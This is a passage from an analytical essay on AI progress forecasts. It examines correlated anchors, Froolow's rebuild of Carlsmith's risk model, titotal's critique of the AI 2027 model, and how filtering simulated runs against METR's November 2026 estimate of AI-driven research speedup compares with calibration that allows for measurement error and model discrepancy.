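The anchors did give similar dates. Kokotajlo described the answers as independent and took their agreement as a reason for slightly more confidence. This treats the anchors as three measurements of the same date, whose errors partly cancel, whereas a mixture treats them as three rival accounts. If n measurements each have an error with standard deviation σ, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, their average has a standard deviation of

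σ · √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With three anchors and σ at 12 months, the result is 6.9 months if the errors are independent and 11.2 months if their correlation is 0.8, only slightly below the 12 months for a single anchor.

The correlation is probably high. All three anchors use the same projections of compute and labour, the same equations for research progress and the same assumption that data keeps pace with algorithms. If compute grows more slowly than projected, all three dates are too early. The same people also chose the parameters for each anchor. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but they acknowledge that their existing views may have subconsciously biased them. Lifland had also seen the results of the simple uplift model before he set his uplift parameters.

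Using three anchors allows for one structural uncertainty, which is how to recognise in advance the level of capability that counts as AC. If time horizons turned out to be a poor guide to that level, the other two anchors would reduce the resulting error in the forecast. But agreement between the anchors is no evidence about the equations they share, and a mixture of the anchors assigns no probability to errors in those equations.

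### Froolow's change to a risk model

Structure also matters when the output is a probability instead of a date. Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 model of the risk from advanced AI multiplies the probabilities of six steps to get the chance of a catastrophe. Froolow, a modeller with experience in health economics, reviewed the discussion of AI risk on three online forums and found many methods for estimating the probabilities, but only one fully published structure, Carlsmith's.

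Froolow questioned the assumption that time does not matter. In Carlsmith's product, a catastrophe follows whenever all six steps go badly, even if researchers would have made AI safe before it happened. Froolow rebuilt the model as a race between a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, an unrelated catastrophe and a complete solution to aligning AI with human intentions. Every transition takes an uncertain amount of time. Froolow ran the simulation thousands of times, with inputs from a 2022 survey of people interested in AI risk, and counted how often each outcome came first.

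The estimated risk of an out-of-control AI catastrophe fell from 9.8% to 6.7%, so something else came first in about a third of the cases that were catastrophes under the original structure. If a catastrophe took ten years on average and a solution took 22, each with a constant chance per year, the solution would also come first about a third of the time. Wider distributions for Carlsmith's six probabilities would not reproduce this effect, because none of the six concerns which event happens first.

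The 6.7% estimate also has structural problems. Froolow's model assumes that alignment is solved in a single step, after which the risk drops to zero, and Froolow concedes that this is probably unrealistic. The survey questions were also partly ambiguous. A different change to the structure could raise the estimate. Nate Soares objected that multiplying six probabilities treats catastrophe as an outcome that requires all six conditions to hold, and that one could equally assume catastrophe by default and ask how many things must go right to prevent it. Froolow noted that Soares had not attached probabilities to this version. Averaging Carlsmith's and Froolow's models would not account for Soares's objection, since both follow Carlsmith's steps to catastrophe.

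### The dispute over the AI 2027 model

The most detailed public argument over model structure is about the model behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. A computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model in June 2025. The project replied at length later that year and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes.

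The simpler version of the model extrapolated time horizons until they were long enough for an SC. It gave roughly 45% probability to a *superexponential* curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T₀ months and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, infinitely many doublings take

T₀ + T₀(1 − α) + T₀(1 − α)² + … = T₀/α

With T₀ at 4.5 months and α at 0.1, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. The starting horizon does not appear in the formula. Titotal objected that an AI with a one-nanosecond horizon would therefore reach infinity on the same date as one with a 15-minute horizon. The model's makers had given little justification for this curve, and in the original version they did not vary α or the starting horizon.

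The project answered that a lower starting horizon should go with a longer first doubling time, because doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, not as time passes. Getting from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes about 36 doublings, and if each earlier one took longer by the same rule, they would add roughly 160 years. The reply is coherent, but it means that a forecaster who makes the starting horizon uncertain cannot draw it independently of the doubling time. The project agreed that an uncertain starting horizon was plausible but expected it to have little effect.

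The project admitted that its published reasoning for the curve was underdeveloped, but it defended the curve. Time horizons are measured by how long tasks take people. The project argued that an AI that is better than people at coding tasks of every length therefore has an infinite time horizon, so the trend must outgrow an exponential at some point. It added that the skills needed for very long tasks, such as planning and correcting mistakes, carry over from one task to another. The project thought it should have given superexponential growth a probability above 45%. Titotal doubted that time horizons ever become infinite and thought longer tasks might be especially hard for AI because it has far fewer examples of them to learn from.

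The model mixed this curve, at about 45%, with an exponential one, also at about 45%, and a slower one, at 10%. A commenter on the critique noticed that parameter inflation can then have an odd effect: widening the slower branches out of caution can make the median forecast earlier. Suppose the superexponential runs all reach SC within 18 months. The overall median is then the date by which a further 5% of all runs reach it, which is the 9th percentile of the other runs. If those runs have a median of 60 months and the logarithm of their wait has a standard deviation of 0.4, the overall median is 35 months. Doubling the standard deviation to 0.8 brings it forward to 21 months.

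Titotal also tested the model's structure by running it backwards. The model assumed that AI speeds up AI research, and its code implied that progress in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022. Nikola Jurkovic, one of the forecasters, had estimated the actual speedup at only 3 to 30%. The error was in how the code interpolated between today's speedup of 1.1 and an SC's 8.5. At the halfway point, it gave √(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.1. Lifland had intended to interpolate the gain above 1, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.9. The two formulas agree at both ends, so changing the end values would not have exposed the mistake. Correcting it delayed the median forecast arrival of an SC by nine months.

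The project made changes in response to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, along with a few smaller ones of its own. Together, these moved the median with Lifland's parameters from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of an SC by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The project called revisions of this size normal in a young field and noted that 30% was still substantial.

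Its next model made an even larger change. With median parameters, the superexponential version of the old model reached SC in January 2027, and the AI Futures Model reached it in December 2031. The project attributes about three of those five years to different equations, which weakened the effect of early automation and included compute for experiments. It attributes another year to lower projections of compute and labour, and the last to other parameter estimates. The new model gave only a 9% chance of an SC before the old model's median date. This comparison is between two simulators, not between a simulator and reality, and the forecasts moved earlier again in 2026. It still shows that changing the equations can matter more than the parameter uncertainty within one model.

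The project's more complex version began with RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks on which METR compares AI with human experts. The write-up showed an S-shaped curve fitted to past scores, which gave an 80% probability that AI would match the best human between early 2026 and early 2027. Titotal found that the code never used this fit. The forecasters had instead entered their own distributions, and Lifland's 80% interval ran from September 2025 to January 2031. The forecasters said the fit had informed these estimates and the write-up should have been clearer. Lifland had widened the interval because he thought the extrapolation understated the uncertainty.

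This is parameter inflation, because Lifland expressed his doubts about the curve as uncertainty in a date that the simulation then sampled. The doubts were reasonable, since the modellers had to guess the curve's upper limit. Titotal showed that an unrestricted fit put the AI scores close to their ceiling already, and that with a limit of 1.4 the scores would never reach 1.5, which the modellers took as the best human's level. But readers saw a narrow interval from a fitted curve in one place and a wide one in the simulation, with no statement that the difference allowed for the curve being wrong.

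Titotal's broader complaint was that the model had too many parameters for 11 data points and covered a narrow slice of the possible futures. Titotal drew six curves that all arguably fit the data if one accepts plausible reasons for ignoring some of the points. On these curves, superhuman coding arrives in anywhere from less than a year to ten years, or never. The project liked this part of the critique and agreed that simpler models are better, other things being equal. But it argued that forecasters using a simpler model would allow for the omitted factors by intuition, and that equations make those allowances visible. The same argument is a reason to write Lifland's extra year and a half as a term with a stated distribution.

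Titotal also thought that people should not base life decisions on such a model and should instead make plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty. The project agreed about robust plans but replied that "extreme uncertainty" is hard to act on without numbers. It could mean an equal chance of artificial general intelligence in each of the next thousand years, or some weight on the views of company executives who expect it within a few years, and these call for very different plans. Titotal could have turned this uncertainty into a forecast by putting weights on the six curves, but endorsed none of them and declined to offer another model.

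## How have the stated spreads held up against events?

Until a company has an AC, forecasters can only check quantities that lead up to it, such as compute growth, benchmark scores, revenue and, since November 2026, an outside estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Several well-known forecasts have missed some of these by wide margins.

### Biological anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra forecast when developers would be able to train an artificial general intelligence. Cotra used *biological anchors*, such as the computing power of a human brain or all the computation that animal brains did during evolution, to guess how much compute this would take. The forecast was the date when effective compute would reach a weighted average of these guesses, with a median of 2053. Tom Davidson's 2023 model also accounted for AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median to about 2043.

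According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts both had effective compute growing 3.6-fold a year. In 2025 John Crox reviewed Davidson's model using Epoch AI's data and put the real growth at 10.7-fold. Growth of ten orders of magnitude takes 18 years at the first rate and just under ten at the second. On a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of the shortfall came from algorithmic progress, which lets developers reach the same performance with less compute. Cotra and Davidson assumed about 30% a year, but the real figure was about 200%. With the newer figures, Davidson's equations give 2030.

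The error was therefore mostly in a parameter. Cotra reported spending less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main input. The estimate came mainly from a paper on image classifiers, in which the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, and Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI. The compute needed halves every 32 months if progress is 30% a year and every 7.6 months if it is 200%.

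Parameter inflation could have covered this error, but only with a very wide distribution. Suppose Cotra had given the halving time a lognormal distribution with a median of 32 months. For 7.6 months to be its 10th percentile, the standard deviation of the logarithm would have to be 1.1, and the 80% interval would extend to 11 years. In the coding uplift example, the inflated standard deviation was only 0.6.

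Cotra used a single value. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for safety, criticised the model as overconfident for this reason and wanted distributions that could change over time. The published forecast gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as today's median.

Part of the error came from the models' structure. Neither model allowed for training runs getting longer, which added to the growth of compute. Later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress differs about tenfold between easy and hard tasks, so the rate measured on image classifiers was a different quantity from the one the model needed. The corrected date of 2030 shows that the old inputs were wrong, but it can't confirm the equations because it is itself a forecast.

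### From AI 2027 to the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 revision is a clearer case of structural error. It moved the forecast for full coding automation three to five years later, and most of that shift came from changed equations. Over the next eight months, the forecast dates moved earlier again. In April 2026 the project reported that Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of the present doubling time of time horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and had lowered his estimate of the horizon an AC needs from three years to one. On a simple exponential trend, the second change alone removes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 doublings, or about six months. By August his median for AC was two years earlier than at the start of the year.

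In December the forecasters decided that their equations had exaggerated AI's early effect on research. Eleven months later, that effect turned out to be larger than they expected, so the correction may have gone too far. A discrepancy function δ whose mean was based on the December experience alone would have made the November forecast worse.

### Grading a scenario

*AI 2027* also made many checkable predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared each quantity's actual growth with its growth in the scenario and found progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July they had raised this to about 75%, and in August Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70 to 90%.

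The average combines very different results. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the project originally published, because that curve contained an error.

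The worst result was for the speedup that AI gives to software R&D. The blog Second Thoughts objected that the speedup was at only 17% of its predicted level, and that the 65% mainly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. One of the scenario's authors replied that revenue had since overtaken the prediction. Lifland and Kokotajlo attribute the low R&D figure mostly to having lowered their estimate for early 2025, so that their estimate for the end of the year was about what they had originally assumed for the beginning.

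The results range from 17% to over 100% of the scenario's pace, so no single pace fits them all. The date implied by the average is also uncertain. AC would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace and in early 2028 at 60%. The grading doesn't test a spread, because a scenario is one path without probabilities.

*AI 2027* was unusual in predicting faster progress than occurred. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a range of forecasters against 18 months of progress and found that nearly all of them had expected too little. Superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events, were among those who expected the least. The main exceptions were the leaders of AI companies, who were slightly too optimistic.

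### The surprise of November 2026

From August to October 2026, a small METR team spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewing about fifteen of its staff. Their main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that AECI scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

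Lifland and colleagues inferred from this that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times what it would otherwise be. Roughly, a pace of 1.9 is 0.9 above normal, and 80% of 0.9 is 0.72, which gives a speedup of about 1.7. Their forecasts were less than three months old. Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive from their model, had put the probability of a speedup of at least 1.7x by November below 4%. In August he had taken some confidence from the agreement of three methods, but all three used the same equations for research progress.

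A 1.7x speedup in overall progress implies a much larger speedup for the researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates the uplift to researchers needed to double overall progress. Progress comes from both training compute and better software, and AI mainly speeds up the software, so software would have to improve about two to three times as fast. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which brings Cotra's estimate to about 10x. In an informal poll in October, Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 12x.

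The three-parameter model started from an uplift of 2x in August and would have reached about 2.4x by the end of October. A true uplift of 12x would be about three doublings above the model's forecast, or seven times the standard deviation of δ in the earlier examples. The poll covered all of the researchers' work while the model covers only coding, but that difference can hardly explain so large a gap. Either the staff exaggerated or the starting value of 2x was too low.

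Some evidence suggests that the August forecast was wrong about the present as well as the future. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was surprised that anyone was surprised, because Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5x about six weeks earlier.

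### Keeping the model and filtering its runs

In response, Lifland and colleagues extrapolated recent trends with simple models, which put SAR between July 2027 and mid-2028. They also kept the AI Futures Model and its parameter distributions but discarded every simulated run that did not match the estimate of 1.7x for November. In the remaining runs, the median date for SAR was February 2027. Before the METR report, Kokotajlo had given SAR only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

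Filtering runs is a form of calibration. If η(θ) is the speedup that the model gives for parameters θ, and z is the observed speedup, it amounts to

weight of a run = 1 if η(θ) = z, and 0 otherwise

This is the Kennedy-O'Hagan equation with both the discrepancy term δ and the measurement error set to zero. It assumes the model is exactly right for some θ and attributes the whole gap between forecast and outcome to the parameters.

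The surviving runs fit the 1.7x by having unusually good AI research taste. In the median one, AI already had the taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. Better taste speeds up all later research, so these runs continue to accelerate and reach SAR sooner than the simple extrapolations. The filter would have kept runs with unusually good taste even if the 1.7x had another cause.

When Lifland and colleagues required the model to match a second estimate, a speedup of 1.2x in May, as well as the November figure, the forecast date for SAR moved later. Most runs that matched only the November figure had been below 1.2x in May, so their speedup rose faster than the two estimates imply.

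The forecast also rests on the far tail of the original distribution. Fewer than 400 of the 10,000 runs would reach 1.7x by November, and that number depends on parameter ranges that the forecasters largely chose by intuition. Wide parameter ranges can keep a faulty model in use. Here, narrower ranges might have left no matching runs, and the forecasters would have had to change the equations.

The authors looked for faults in an analysis they call highly preliminary. Their candidate explanations include both different parameter values and changes to the modelling, and the first on their list concerns coding by AIs that are close to AC. Only the explanations based on parameter values would justify the filtered forecast as it stands.

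### How precise is the estimate of 1.7x?

METR said it would not be surprised if the true acceleration were nearer 1.3x or 3x. If AI caused 80% of it, the speedup from AI could be from about 1.2x to 2.6x. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the result also depends on how one analyses the benchmarks. Different choices give 1.1x to 2.9x, and including models from other companies gives 1.4x. Bot Mutiny reports that this lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

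Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redacted material includes METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration mainly to AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The unredacted evidence mostly concerns well-specified tasks.

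Even the published scores fit more than one explanation. In a LessWrong comment, *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted them and found that a one-off jump with Anthropic's Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate, also fits well. METR had ruled out only a jump with no change in the rate. The jump would raise capability permanently but only once, whereas a faster rate keeps adding to it, so the two explanations imply different forecasts.

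A small calculation shows how much measurement error and a discrepancy term could matter. If the August model had a median speedup of 1.25x for November and a 4% chance of 1.7x or more, its standard deviation on a logarithmic scale is 0.18. The 1.25x is an assumption, but Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15x to 1.3x. If 1.2x to 2.6x is an 80% interval, the error in the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.29. Giving the discrepancy term δ a standard deviation of 0.2 means assuming that the model's speedup is typically off by about a fifth. As in the survey example, each source accounts for a share of the surprise in proportion to its variance.

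| Assumptions | Chance of an estimate of 1.7x or more | Speedup explained by the parameters | Best estimate of the true speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| No measurement error, no δ | 4% | 1.70x | 1.70x |
| Measurement error only | 18% | 1.36x | 1.36x |
| δ only | 12% | 1.43x | 1.70x |
| Both | 22% | 1.33x | 1.44x |

The first row corresponds to filtering. Allowing for measurement error alone makes the November result much less surprising and removes most of the change in the parameters. The discrepancy term removes some more of that change and allows for a real speedup caused by something outside the model.

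In practice, the forecasters would replace the filter with a weight for every run:

weight of a run = exp( −(ln z − ln η(θ))² / (2(σ_δ² + σ_ε²)) )

where σ_δ and σ_ε are the standard deviations of the discrepancy and the measurement error. With the numbers above, a run with a speedup of 1.25x keeps 68% of the weight of one that matches 1.7x exactly. The SAR median would then land somewhere between February 2027 and the end of 2028. Where exactly depends on whether the discrepancy lasts and on whether it feeds back into research, and the November estimate provides no information about either.

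### Other explanations and contrary evidence

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first largely endorsed METR's findings but later came to doubt them. One reason is that METR was confident that training compute had not caused the acceleration but did not rule out experimental compute. A company whose researchers have become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli calculates from a model of Greenblatt's that doubling experimental compute relative to its trend would speed up overall progress by 1.24x. If it did double, dividing the total speedup of 1.9x by 1.24 leaves about 1.5x for everything else.

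This would be an error in the AI Futures Model's inputs, since the model takes the growth of compute as given. Halstead had warned in August that the compute projections dated from the previous December and that he now expected more investment. He also mentioned a rumour that developers had unused room for improvement in pretraining, which might produce above-trend progress in 2026. A filter that can change only the model's parameters would adjust them to account for both effects.

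Tadepalli also finds the reported uplifts implausible, because if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its frontier models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of headcount, or 30% of the team's compute, to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies an uplift of only about 1.3x, which would speed up overall progress by 10 to 12%.

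The comparison is less damaging than it looks because OpenAI's question used an older AI system as the alternative, so the 1.3x excludes any uplift GPT-5.2 already provided. Tadepalli also expects the true uplift to be higher. But the disagreement is large enough to dominate a forecast. If one treats the figures as coding uplift and starts the three-parameter model at the end of October, the model forecasts AC in February 2027 with 12x and in April 2029 with 1.3x.

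Another objection is that SAR may not lead to TED-AI. Automating AI research may not be enough to match experts in every other field, for example if progress there requires data that is slow to collect. Lifland and colleagues also moved their TED-AI forecasts, to a 35 to 65% chance before 2028, but METR's report contains no evidence about the link from SAR to TED-AI, which is a structural assumption that the November data could not test.

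Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. It attributed the above-trend score of one of its new Gemini 4 models to more compute and organisational investment. Tadepalli thinks DeepMind's return to the frontier is evidence against AI uplift being the decisive factor.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark forecasts with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the time horizons inferred from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at Kokotajlo's doubling time of 4 months. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew more slowly than the benchmark trend from June to October, so shifting the forecast by a constant 20 months would not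 correct it.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the November update but puts the probability of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He notes that past observations are noisy and that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can produce very different dates.

### What a handful of misses can prove

The record contains fewer independent cases than it seems to. Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts made the same mistake about algorithmic progress. The same group wrote *AI 2027* and the AI Futures Model, and its forecasters all relied on one METR report in November. Correlation reduces the information these cases provide, as it does for the three anchors in the AI Futures Model. Four cases whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 provide only as much information as 1.6 independent ones.

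Even if the misses were independent, so few would prove little. If five forecasters each give a well-calibrated 80% interval and their errors are independent, there is still a 26% chance that at least two of them miss. People are also more likely to remember and review forecasts that went wrong, so the record looks worse than a random sample would.

The cases provide even less evidence about which treatment is better. Either a much wider distribution for algorithmic progress or a large enough discrepancy function would have covered Cotra's error. In the calculation for November, an estimate of 1.7x or more had an 18% chance without δ and a 22% chance with it, so observing such an estimate hardly favours either treatment. The trend has already had at least one lasting break, which a wider distribution for the slope cannot produce. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* examined four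 measures of capability and found that three had sped up, apparently because of reasoning models. Two separate straight lines predicted those three best. But a forecaster could have added the possibility of a break to the equations instead of using a discrepancy function.

The two treatments disagree more about what happens next. If the parameters explain the whole 1.7x, the acceleration should continue and SAR should come soon, but if part of it is a temporary discrepancy, the pace should fall back. Several more measurements of the speedup could begin to show which explanation is right, provided their errors are smaller than METR's. Checking whether SAR has arrived by February 2027 will not be enough, because even the filtered model gives a 50% chance that it arrives later.
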